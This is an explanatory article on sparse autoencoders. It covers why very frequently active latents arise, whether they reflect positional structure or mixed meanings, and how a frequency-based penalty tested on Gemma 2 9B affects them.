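# Very frequently active sparse autoencoder features: positional structure or hidden polysemy

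## Sparse autoencoders and how often a latent fires

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few parts that researchers hope people can interpret. Each part comes from one of the autoencoder's many hidden units, called latents, and nearly all of them should be inactive on any given piece of text. Some latents nevertheless fire on 10% to 50% of all text, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes these as hard to interpret from their activation patterns alone. Such a latent may combine unrelated meanings, or it may track a single property that the model uses constantly, such as position in the text.

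A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 Small, which several of the studies below use, this vector has 768 entries. Examining individual entries or neurons reveals little. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

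The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which a model represents far more concepts than its vector has dimensions by giving each concept a direction instead of its own entry. Only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present on any one token, because few directions then interfere with each other. Under the hypothesis, the directions stay fixed across all inputs, and each input uses only a small subset of them.

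If that picture is roughly right, a network that has many more latents than the vector has entries, and can use only a few at a time, should recover the directions, with one latent per concept. Researchers call such a latent monosemantic. Training may not produce this result, because the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse use. Whether it does depends on whether the model's concepts really are sparse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be worth having even if superposition turned out to be false.

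Much of the literature calls the autoencoder's units "features". Sun and colleagues prefer "latents", which leaves "feature" free for whatever the language model itself represents. The distinction matters when asking whether a latent matches a feature.

### The equations, and four ways to enforce sparsity

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token, with $n$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The encoder computes the latents' activations and the decoder adds up their contributions:

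$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which latent $i$ reads the activation. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, which is scaled by $f_i(x)$ and added to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when the latent fires. The function $\sigma$ turns the encoder's raw outputs, called pre-activations, into activations that are zero or positive. A latent can therefore push the reconstruction only one way along its direction, so a signal that runs both ways needs two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether latents must be restricted in this way.

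The older scheme uses a ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The second term is the sum of all activations times a coefficient $\lambda$. It penalizes every unit of activation, so training drives to zero the activations that contribute little, but it also shrinks the useful ones. For example, suppose a single latent should reproduce the value 1, with $\lambda = 1$. If its activation is $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$. The derivative is zero at $f = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the loss is lowest when the activation is half the true value.

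Later schemes separate which latents fire from how strongly they fire. In the Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, one encoder path, the gate, switches latents on or off, and another sets the magnitude of those that are on. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models up to GPT-4. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

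The last scheme is JumpReLU, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$; a pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged and one below it becomes zero. The penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. A tiny change in a threshold does not change this number, so ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting the threshold. The method instead uses an estimate based on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold. A Gated encoder whose two paths share weights up to a scale factor is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder, though the training losses differ. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and Sun and colleagues took most of their frequent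 latents from that collection.

### Firing frequency, L0 and the histogram

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens in some dataset on which its activation is above zero:

$$\nu_i = \Pr\left[f_i(x) > 0\right]$$

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The two quantities describe the same table of zeros and non-zeros, with a row for every token and a column for every latent. Frequency averages down a column, while L0 counts across each row and then averages the counts. Summing all the columns must give the same total as summing all the rows, hence

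$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \nu_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{\nu} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

The mean firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents. This holds exactly, whether the latents fire independently or always in company.

Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents, the size Sun and colleagues focus on, and an L0 of 82. The mean frequency is 82 / 16,384, or 0.5%, so a latent that fires on 30% of tokens fires 60 times as often as the average one. A hundred such latents would account for 30 of the 82 active latents on an average token, while making up 0.6% of the dictionary.

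The identity limits how many latents can fire frequently. With an L0 of 82, at most 820 latents can fire on 10% of tokens or more, and only if all the others never fire. Within that limit, firing can be distributed in different ways. An L0 of 82 could come from 16,384 latents that each fire on 0.5% of tokens or from 82 that fire on every token, and a penalty on L0 would be the same in both cases.

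Researchers plot a histogram to see how firing is distributed across latents. The horizontal axis shows firing frequency, usually on a logarithmic scale because the values span many orders of magnitude, and the vertical axis shows the number of latents at each frequency. Frequent latents form a thin tail on the right. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80, had a frequency above 10%, even in the least sparse autoencoders. Though a tiny share of the dictionary, 75 latents that each fired on 30% of tokens would still account for more than 22 of the active latents on an average token. Other autoencoders have much heavier tails. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) surveys more than 600 autoencoders and reports that 0.02–0.04% of latents fire on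 over 90% of inputs in the median autoencoder and 10.18% do in the worst.

Dead latents, at the far left, never or almost never fire. The JumpReLU paper counts a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in ten million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures, and they reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder. Dead latents lower the mean firing rate. If half of the 16,384 latents in the example were dead, the remaining ones would average 1%, and the latent at 30% would fire 30 times as often as that average, compared with 60 times the average over all latents. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between two autoencoders should either count dead latents in both averages or exclude them from both.

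### The 10% line and what moves a latent across it

Most papers on the subject treat a latent as very frequently active if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues call such latents dense, and the JumpReLU paper calls their frequency very high. This threshold is not derived from theory. It is 20 times the mean frequency in the worked example and would be 160 times the mean in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and the same L0. Gao and colleagues also trained small autoencoders with 2,048 latents, of which 512 were active on each token. Their latents fire on 25% of tokens on average, so the average latent is dense.

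The choice of cut-off can change a result. The JumpReLU paper finds that TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders do. At a 1% cut-off, Gated autoencoders have about as many as JumpReLU ones, or considerably more when L0 is high. Sun and colleagues counted latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B at cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They found spikes in the first five layers at 5% and 10%, but no similar spikes at 20% and 30%. A claim about dense latents is therefore more trustworthy if it holds at several cut-offs than if it holds only at 10%.

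How often a latent fires depends partly on the text, whereas its decoder direction is fixed. A latent for Python code may fire on most tokens of a programming corpus and almost none of a collection of poems. Sun and colleagues took the frequencies of the Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and measured those of their own TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens of C4, a corpus of web pages. Both sources are reasonable, but a latent that fires on 9% of tokens in one is not usefully different from a latent that fires on 11% in the other.

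A latent's measured frequency can also depend on context length, the fixed number of tokens a model processes at once. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, while the JumpReLU paper measured frequencies on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A latent that fires only on the first 100 tokens of every context would have a frequency of 9.8% on sequences of 1,024 tokens, just too low to count as dense, but would fire on every token in sequences of 64. The frequency of a latent that follows position therefore means very little without the context length.

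A related problem is that many models place a special marker at the start of each context, and an autoencoder may have latents that fire only on that marker. Such a latent has a frequency of 1.6% in contexts of 64 tokens, three times the mean in the worked example, and 0.1% in contexts of 1,024 tokens. The JumpReLU paper excludes special tokens from its counts, so the latent's measured frequency would be zero.

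A latent's measured frequency also depends on the threshold for counting it as active. The natural choice is to count any activation above zero, but with a ReLU this includes a good deal of noise, because the pre-activation can be slightly positive when the concept is absent. A JumpReLU threshold removes those cases. TopK removes most of them too, but its effective threshold varies from token to token with the activations of the other latents. Two autoencoders could therefore contain nearly the same direction and give it quite different frequencies. Zhang and Wang count a latent as firing only when its activation reaches a fixed value $\epsilon$, which handles the noise but adds another number to report.

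### Firing often, firing strongly and having several meanings

A high frequency says that a latent is on for many tokens. It does not say how much the latent contributes when it is on. Zhang and Wang keep the two apart by measuring, besides frequency, the mean activation of a latent over all inputs:

$$m_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_i(x)\right]$$

A latent that fires at strength 1 on 30% of tokens has a mean activation of 0.3, the same as one that fires at strength 60 on 0.5% of tokens. Another measure, called dominance, is the latent's share of the total activation on each input, averaged over inputs. A latent with an activation of 5 on a token where all latents together sum to 50 has a dominance of 10% on that token, and it may not fire at all on the next. Frequency, mean activation and dominance can rank latents differently. For example, a latent can be active on half of a corpus, barely above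 its threshold each time, and contribute little to any single reconstruction.

We can compute how often and how strongly a latent fires directly from its activations, but someone has to judge how many meanings it has by checking whether the tokens it fires on have one thing in common. For the JumpReLU paper, five people looked at examples and answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether a latent was mostly monosemantic.

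A latent can fire often and still have only one meaning. Suppose a latent fires on every token inside quotation marks and on no others, and the dataset is a collection of novels in which dialogue makes up 30% of the text. The latent is dense by any of the usual cut-offs, yet one short sentence describes it completely. It would have the same meaning on a volume of tax law but would hardly ever fire.

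Zhang and Wang describe the opposite case, also hypothetical, of a polysemantic latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in all. That is a fiftieth of the mean frequency in the worked example, so a search for frequent latents would miss this one.

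## Why a frequently active latent is suspected

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can store more features than it has dimensions because each feature is rarely present. On this view, a latent that fires on a third of all tokens cannot match one of these rare features, so it is probably a mixture of several, or noise that happens to improve the reconstruction. Each step of this argument is reasonable but supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

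The link between rarity and storage comes from experiments on very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Each number stood for a feature and was zero with a probability the researchers varied. When five features were always present and the network had two dimensions, it stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

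Suppose two features occur independently and share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. When only one is present, its sign identifies it, so the features interfere only when both occur on the same token. If each occurs on 0.5% of tokens, one appearance in 200 coincides with the other feature. If each occurs on 30% of tokens, three in ten do. Sharing a dimension therefore causes less interference between rare features than between common ones.

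The results of Elhage and colleagues give no reason to expect that common features are absent. Their toy networks also stored features that were always present, as long as these mattered enough for the reconstruction, and gave each one its own direction. By the same logic, a model with 768 dimensions could reserve 30 of them for features needed on every token and leave 738 for the rare features to share. This is an extrapolation, because Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all the features in an experiment the same rarity, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

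A latent that fires on a third of tokens cannot match a concept that appears on one token in a thousand, but it could match a common property. Every token has a position and a grammatical class, and after every token the model predicts what comes next with some degree of certainty. Sun and colleagues point out that position is always relevant to prediction. For example, a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop.

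When a latent tracks a property that every token has to some degree, its firing frequency depends mostly on its threshold. For example, a latent that tracks distance from the start of a 1,024-token context and fires once that distance passes 700 tokens would fire on 32% of tokens. Raising the threshold to 900 would reduce this to 12% without changing the latent's meaning.

A latent that mixes rare features would need many of them to be active this often. If each feature occurs on 0.5% of tokens, reaching a frequency of 30% takes 60 features if no two ever appear together, and about 71 if they appear independently. The latent would add the same decoder direction for all of them, which improves the reconstruction only if their own directions share a component. A mixture of a few fairly common features seems more plausible. Sun and colleagues generally defend dense latents, but they suspect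 that some are noisy aggregates of sparse features, and they consider telling the two kinds apart an open problem.

### The cost of a frequent latent in bits

Another reason for suspicion does not depend on superposition. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which latents fire and how strongly. The receiver uses these to rebuild the activation to within an agreed error. The description length is the number of bits sent, and a shorter description counts as a better explanation if the accuracy is the same.

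If the sender encodes each latent separately, the average cost of saying whether a latent with firing frequency $p$ is on is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0.88 bits per token at a frequency of 30% and 0.045 bits at 0.5%. The sender must also transmit the strength of each activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for this in an example, which gives the following costs:

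| Firing frequency | Bits per token for whether it fires | Bits per token for its strength | Total bits per token | Total bits per firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 16.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 2.10 | 2.98 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.0 |

The per-token penalty for a latent active on 30% of tokens is about 37 times that for one active on 0.5%. The more active latent has to contribute a good deal to the reconstruction to be worth including, and in this sense the suspicion is justified.

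The latent's firing is still informative, even though it is frequent. A yes-or-no signal can carry at most one bit, and this one carries 0.88. Learning that a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens is silent provides almost no information, since it is silent on 199 of every 200 tokens. A latent that fires on every token carries no information by firing, though its activation strength may still carry some. Bits measure only the amount of information, and a person may be unable to put that information into words.

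The last column of the table also complicates the case against frequent latents. Identifying each firing of a frequent latent takes fewer bits than identifying each firing of a rare one. In an autoencoder with an L0 of 82, specifying which latents are on takes roughly 740 bits per token if 16,384 latents each fire on 0.5% of tokens, but about 240 bits if 273 latents each fire on 30% of tokens. Description length therefore counts against a frequent latent only if rarer latents could replace it with few enough firings to offset the extra bits each firing requires.

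Ayonrinde and colleagues compare whole autoencoders in the same way. For an existing GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, they estimate a description length of 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token sequence would have an L0 of 1 and take 13,993 bits. The comparison is slightly biased toward the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing. Still, the shortest description seems to lie between very dense and very sparse.

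They found the same pattern when they trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones with equal reconstruction error. Very sparse autoencoders learned latents that resembled whole digits, and dense ones learned small fragments or blurry patterns spread across the image. Autoencoders of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents resembled pen strokes. This is some evidence that density harms interpretability, but it concerns the density of an entire dictionary rather than a few frequent latents in an otherwise sparse one.

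A latent that fires more often can sometimes give a shorter description. Suppose a model represents both "animal" and "bird". An autoencoder trained to minimize L0 would do best with one latent for birds and another for all other animals, because the two would never fire together. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it always takes fewer bits to send "animal" first and then, only if an animal is present, whether it is a bird. This scheme has a higher L0, and its "animal" latent fires more often than either latent in the first scheme. It needs a code that takes advantage of the hierarchy to use fewer bits.

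A similar problem arises if a feature needs several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks so that a concept can occupy a plane or a larger subspace. These blocks gave a shorter description of the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, than one-directional latents did at every dictionary width and sparsity level compared. An ordinary autoencoder would have to cover such a subspace with several latents. If the concept were common, some of these latents would fire often, and each would be hard to interpret on its own. The experiment used images and did not examine frequent latents separately, so it does not show that frequent latents in language models arise this way.

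### The comparisons of 2024

Concern about frequent latents grew when researchers moved from the L1 penalty to newer designs. In June 2024 Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK, Gated and standard autoencoders in a set of informal research notes from Anthropic. They used cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%, both well below the 10% that later became usual:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
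|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK autoencoder had fewer active latents per token than the Gated one (20 versus 37) but almost seven times as many latents active more than 1% of the time, so a higher L0 cannot explain the difference. Cunningham and Conerly also write that both the TopK and Gated autoencoders have more dense latents than the standard one. For the Gated autoencoder, this is true only at the lower cut-off, since at 1% it had 8 dense latents and the standard one had 13.

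How they interpreted these latents depended on sparsity. A TopK run with $k = 100$ had dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed "largely uninterpretable". Some runs with high $k$ also had several latents that fired on 20–50% of tokens with no clear explanation. But after looking at the densest latents in a run with $k = 20$, they concluded that frequent latents did not seem pathological at that sparsity. They took the results mainly as a reason to train sparser autoencoders.

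The JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues extended the comparison to a fourth design, with the counts given in the previous section. In its autoencoders with an L0 of about 70, the TopK and JumpReLU histograms have a small separate bump at the high-frequency end. The Gated histogram lacks this bump but has a wide shoulder of latents with frequencies between 1% and 10% that the other two lack, so the ranking of the designs changes with the cut-off.

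Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that frequent JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable, and that they become more interpretable as the autoencoder becomes sparser. They do not break down their published interpretability scores by frequency. Latents drawn at random from the three designs scored about equally, but this is very weak evidence about dense latents because random samples would include so few of them. Five people rated 405 latents in total, and at most 0.06% of latents were dense, so a random sample of that size would contain at most about 0.25 dense latents on average. The automated study used 1,000 latents from each autoencoder, which would include fewer than one dense latent per autoencoder on average.

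The comparisons showed that an autoencoder's design affects how many frequently active latents it has. The evidence that these latents were harder to interpret was weaker, since it came mostly from researchers looking through examples.

### Interpretability scores by frequency

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published scores for latents that fire at different frequencies. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The designs were TopK, Gated, standard JumpReLU and a JumpReLU variant whose penalty is larger for latents that fire frequently.

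To score a latent, researchers showed a language model the text sequences on which the latent fired most strongly, sequences from each part of its activation range, and random sequences on which it did not fire. The language model wrote an explanation of what makes the latent fire. The model then used this explanation to estimate, on a coarse scale, the latent's highest activation in each of a set of unlabeled sequences. The auto-interpretability score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. A score of 1 means the model ranked the sequences correctly, and a score near 0 means the explanation did not help it rank them.

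Smith and colleagues grouped the latents of the standard JumpReLU autoencoders and of the variant by frequency, and found that average scores fell as frequency rose, at every level of sparsity. This is much better evidence than a reading of examples, because the same procedure covered latents across the whole frequency range. But it is a trend in averages, and some latents in the variant autoencoders were both frequent and interpretable at every level of sparsity.

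The result also exposed a weakness in how researchers usually compare autoencoders. The standard method averages the scores $s_i$ of all $M$ latents, giving each the same weight. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting a second average as well, in which each latent counts in proportion to its firing frequency $\nu_i$:

$$S_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i \nu_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \nu_i}$$

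The denominator of the weighted average is L0. The plain average is the expected score of a latent drawn at random from the dictionary, whereas the weighted average is the expected score of a latent drawn at random from all the firings in a text. The weighted average therefore applies to someone who types a sentence and looks at which latents activate.

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad autoencoder. It uses $N$ of its $M$ latents to reconstruct the $N$-dimensional activation completely, which makes those latents as hard to read as the activation's original entries. Each of the other $M - N$ latents fires on one bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens, and is trivial to explain. If $M$ is much larger than $N$, the plain average is excellent, even though the $N$ hard-to-read latents do all the reconstruction.

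Suppose there are $M = 131{,}072$ bigram latents that score 0.9, and $N = 768$ other latents that score 0.1 and fire on every token. The plain average is 0.895. Only one bigram ends at any given token, so at most one bigram latent fires alongside the 768 others, and the weighted average is 0.101.

An autoencoder with an L0 of 769 is clearly not sparse, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale in realistic cases. In the autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 82, 100 latents each fire on 30% of tokens and together account for more than a third of all firings. If these score 0.2 and all the others 0.8, the plain average is still 0.80, while the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.58.

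In the Google DeepMind experiments, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. With weighting, nearly all the autoencoders scored worse as L0 rose, and the Gated ones seemed to do best at low L0. We would expect both results if frequent latents are harder to explain. The weighting is limited, however, because it counts a latent barely above its threshold as much as one that dominates the reconstruction.

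### What the scores can miss

Low scores are evidence against frequent latents only if the test can detect the patterns those latents might follow. An explanation written from short excerpts can mention only what the excerpts show. Suppose a latent fires on every token after the 700th. Its excerpts might come from a recipe, a court ruling and a football report, and the tokens it fires on would have nothing visible in common. The language model would probably label the latent incoherent. Even if it produced the correct rule, it could not use that rule to predict activations on new excerpts without knowing each excerpt's position in the context.

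Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents of several GPT-2 Small autoencoders by hand. One was tied to the first token position, and another, which fired on about 20% of tokens, responded to repetition. Each can be described in a few words, but randomly chosen activations of either typically looked unrelated and uninterpretable. A rater who saw only those excerpts would have rejected both.

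Excerpts also don't show how a latent affects the model's output, so an explanation based only on the input text cannot capture that effect. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that were hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fired. Removing the directions of some of these latents changed the entropy of the model's prediction, meaning that the model spread its probability over possible next tokens more or less evenly than before.

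More generally, the scoring task differs for frequent and rare latents. Suppose the excerpts are 20 tokens long and the latent fires independently on each token. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens is inactive throughout 90% of excerpts, so a good explanation can get much of its score from separating text that contains the concept from text that does not. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is inactive throughout fewer than one excerpt in a thousand, so random sequences without any activation are highly unusual. The language model then has to predict how strong the highest activation is, which is harder than predicting whether there is one. Real latents often fire in long runs, which makes the difference smaller, but some of the downward trend in scores could come from the test itself. Weighting by frequency would then magnify the error, because the latents whose scores the test lowers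 most would count the most.

Smith and colleagues do not consider their scores conclusive. They say that frequent latents may represent meaningful directions that no one has interpreted yet, or that some may be legitimate and others pathological. A commenter on their post suggested that these latents could be the axes of a common multidimensional feature, which would make them fire often and look uninterpretable at a glance.

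These objections weaken the inference from a low score to a mixture of meanings, but they do not show that a low-scoring latent has a hidden meaning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also scored a randomly initialized autoencoder, whose latents are arbitrary directions. It did much worse than the trained ones, but its average correlation was still clearly above zero. A frequent latent with a weak positive score could therefore be a real feature that the excerpts fail to show, or no more meaningful than a random direction.

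## Why training permits frequent latents, and what a penalty against them does

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct their input accurately while limiting how many latents fire on each token. Neither requirement controls how the firing is spread across the dictionary, so a few latents can fire on half of all text if the rest fire a little less. Smith and colleagues attributed frequent latents to this and used a different penalty to discourage them. Most of the frequent latents disappeared, but the experiment doesn't show what happened to the signal they carried.

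### What an L0 penalty fixes and what it leaves free

The standard JumpReLU loss adds a cost $\lambda$ for every latent that is active on a token. Averaged over a training batch of $B$ tokens, this cost is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{B}\lambda\lVert f(x_\alpha)\rVert_0 \;=\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_\alpha)>0\right]\right) \;=\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\nu}_i \;=\; \lambda M\bar{\nu}$$

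This is the earlier identity that L0 equals the sum of the firing frequencies, where $\hat{\nu}_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ estimated from the batch. The penalty is therefore proportional to the mean of the frequency histogram and does not depend on its spread.

In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, L0 is 20 if each latent fires on 2% of tokens. L0 is also 20 if 20 latents each fire on 50% of tokens and the other 980 each fire on about 1.02%, because each group contributes 10. The penalty is $20\lambda$ in both cases, so the arrangement that reconstructs the activations better has the lower loss.

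The same holds on a single token. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and the other latents leave an error of size $a$ along that direction. Firing at strength $a$ removes $a^2$ from the squared error and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. This condition doesn't depend on how often the latent fires on other tokens. Training will therefore favor a frequent latent along any direction in which activations vary strongly on most tokens, whether the variation comes from one property of the text or a dozen.

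TopK reaches the same result without a penalty. Exactly $k$ latents fire on each token (barring ties and negative pre-activations), so the mean frequency is $k/M$, but a single latent can still fire on half of all tokens if it ranks among the top $k$ on each of them. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens while the average stays fixed. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which compares two ways of training BatchTopK autoencoders, holds L0 at 64 for both. Autoencoders with equal L0 can still have different distributions of firing rates, so the paper compares the full distributions separately before ruling them out as an explanation for its results.

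The older L1 penalty grows with activation strength, whereas L0 penalizes strong and weak firings equally. The batch average of the L1 penalty is $\lambda\sum_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ over all tokens. L1 does not control the spread of frequencies either, but it heavily penalizes latents that fire both often and strongly. This may partly explain why Gated autoencoders, which have an L1 penalty on the gate, end up with fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens than TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders do. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

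### A penalty that rises with frequency

JumpReLU has an explicit sparsity term in its loss, which makes it easy to change. Smith and colleagues replaced the L0 term with a quadratic-frequency penalty, whose average over a batch is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\nu}_i\left(1+\frac{\hat{\nu}_i}{\nu_0}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of a latent's frequency, and the constant $\nu_0$ sets the frequency at which it begins to dominate. The experiments used $\nu_0 = 0.1$ and $\nu_0 = 0.01$ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

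With $\nu_0 = 0.1$, the penalty on the dictionary of 1,000 equal latents is now $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 1.2 = 24$, in units of $\lambda$. In the uneven dictionary, the 20 frequent latents contribute $20 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 60$ and the other 980 contribute about 11, for a total of 71. The two dictionaries had the same penalty under L0, but the uneven one's penalty is now about three times as large.

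A simpler candidate was the sum of squared frequencies alone, which needs no extra constant. They rejected it because of what it does to rare latents. The sum can be rewritten as

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\nu}_i^2 = \lambda M\left(\bar{\nu}^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\nu})\right)$$

If the mean frequency is fixed, minimizing this also minimizes the variance, so training pushes every latent's frequency toward the mean. That removes the rare latents along with the frequent ones, but a useful dictionary needs rare latents because some concepts are much rarer than others.

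The quadratic-frequency penalty contains the same variance term, but its linear part protects the rare latents by keeping the penalty for each firing from falling toward zero. The table shows the increase in each penalty from one additional firing, in units of $\lambda$, calculated by differentiating the penalty. The squared penalty has no natural scale, so its column is scaled to equal 1 at a frequency of 2%.

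| Firing frequency | L0 | Quadratic-frequency, $\nu_0 = 0.1$ | Quadratic-frequency, $\nu_0 = 0.01$ | Squared only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.002 | 1.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 21 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 11 | 101 | 25 |

Under the squared penalty, a latent with a firing frequency of 0.01% incurs almost no penalty for firing, so training does little to keep it from firing more. With $\nu_0 = 0.1$, the penalty for firing is nearly flat up to a frequency of 2% and then climbs. With $\nu_0 = 0.01$, it has already doubled at 0.5%, a frequency that many ordinary latents reach.

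In these experiments, the penalty's gradient reached only the thresholds, so its immediate effect is to raise the threshold of a frequent latent. Encoder and decoder directions change only because the higher threshold changes the reconstruction error.

### The experiment on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders whose interpretability scores are described in the previous section. They trained all of these autoencoders from scratch on instruction-tuning data.

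At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse with the new penalty than with standard JumpReLU training. Some increase in error was inevitable because training no longer minimized error at a given L0. The new autoencoders still compared favorably with TopK and Gated ones. The high-frequency end of the histogram largely disappeared, and the rest kept its shape, especially with $\nu_0 = 0.1$, as expected from the penalties in the table.

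The penalty's effect on interpretability is less clear. In the unweighted average, TopK and Gated autoencoders tended to score slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants. In the frequency-weighted average, JumpReLU autoencoders trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than those trained the standard way. Smith and colleagues summarize the effect as neutral to positive.

The weighted score generally fell as L0 rose, but with the quadratic-frequency penalty it began to rise again beyond a certain L0. The researchers had no good explanation and did not investigate further. Frequent latents account for a growing share of all firings as an autoencoder becomes less sparse, so suppressing them could explain why the score stopped falling, but not why it rose.

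Part of the improvement might come from the scoring method, which probably favors rare latents (see the previous section). Suppose training replaces one latent that fires on 30% of tokens with ten that each fire on 3%. If firings are independent across tokens, each of the ten is silent throughout 54% of 20-token excerpts, while the original was silent throughout almost none. The scores could therefore rise even if the ten latents were as hard to interpret as the one they replaced.

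### Removal or splitting

Smith and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that the penalty might divide each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They add that Gated autoencoders may do the same, in which case their low number of frequent latents would not be evidence that their dictionaries are more interpretable.

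It is easy to see why splitting would pay. If $n$ latents share the work of one latent with frequency $\nu$, each firing on a different $1/n$ of its tokens, the total penalty is

$$\lambda\,\nu\left(1+\frac{\nu}{n\,\nu_0}\right)$$

Splitting a latent into $n$ leaves the L0 term unchanged and divides the extra term by $n$. For $\nu = 0.3$ and $\nu_0 = 0.1$, splitting one latent into ten lowers the penalty from $1.2\lambda$ to $0.39\lambda$. If the ten have the same decoder direction as the original, reconstruction need not get worse. The only other drawback is that the split takes up nine more of the dictionary's 131,000 latents, which is a very small share.

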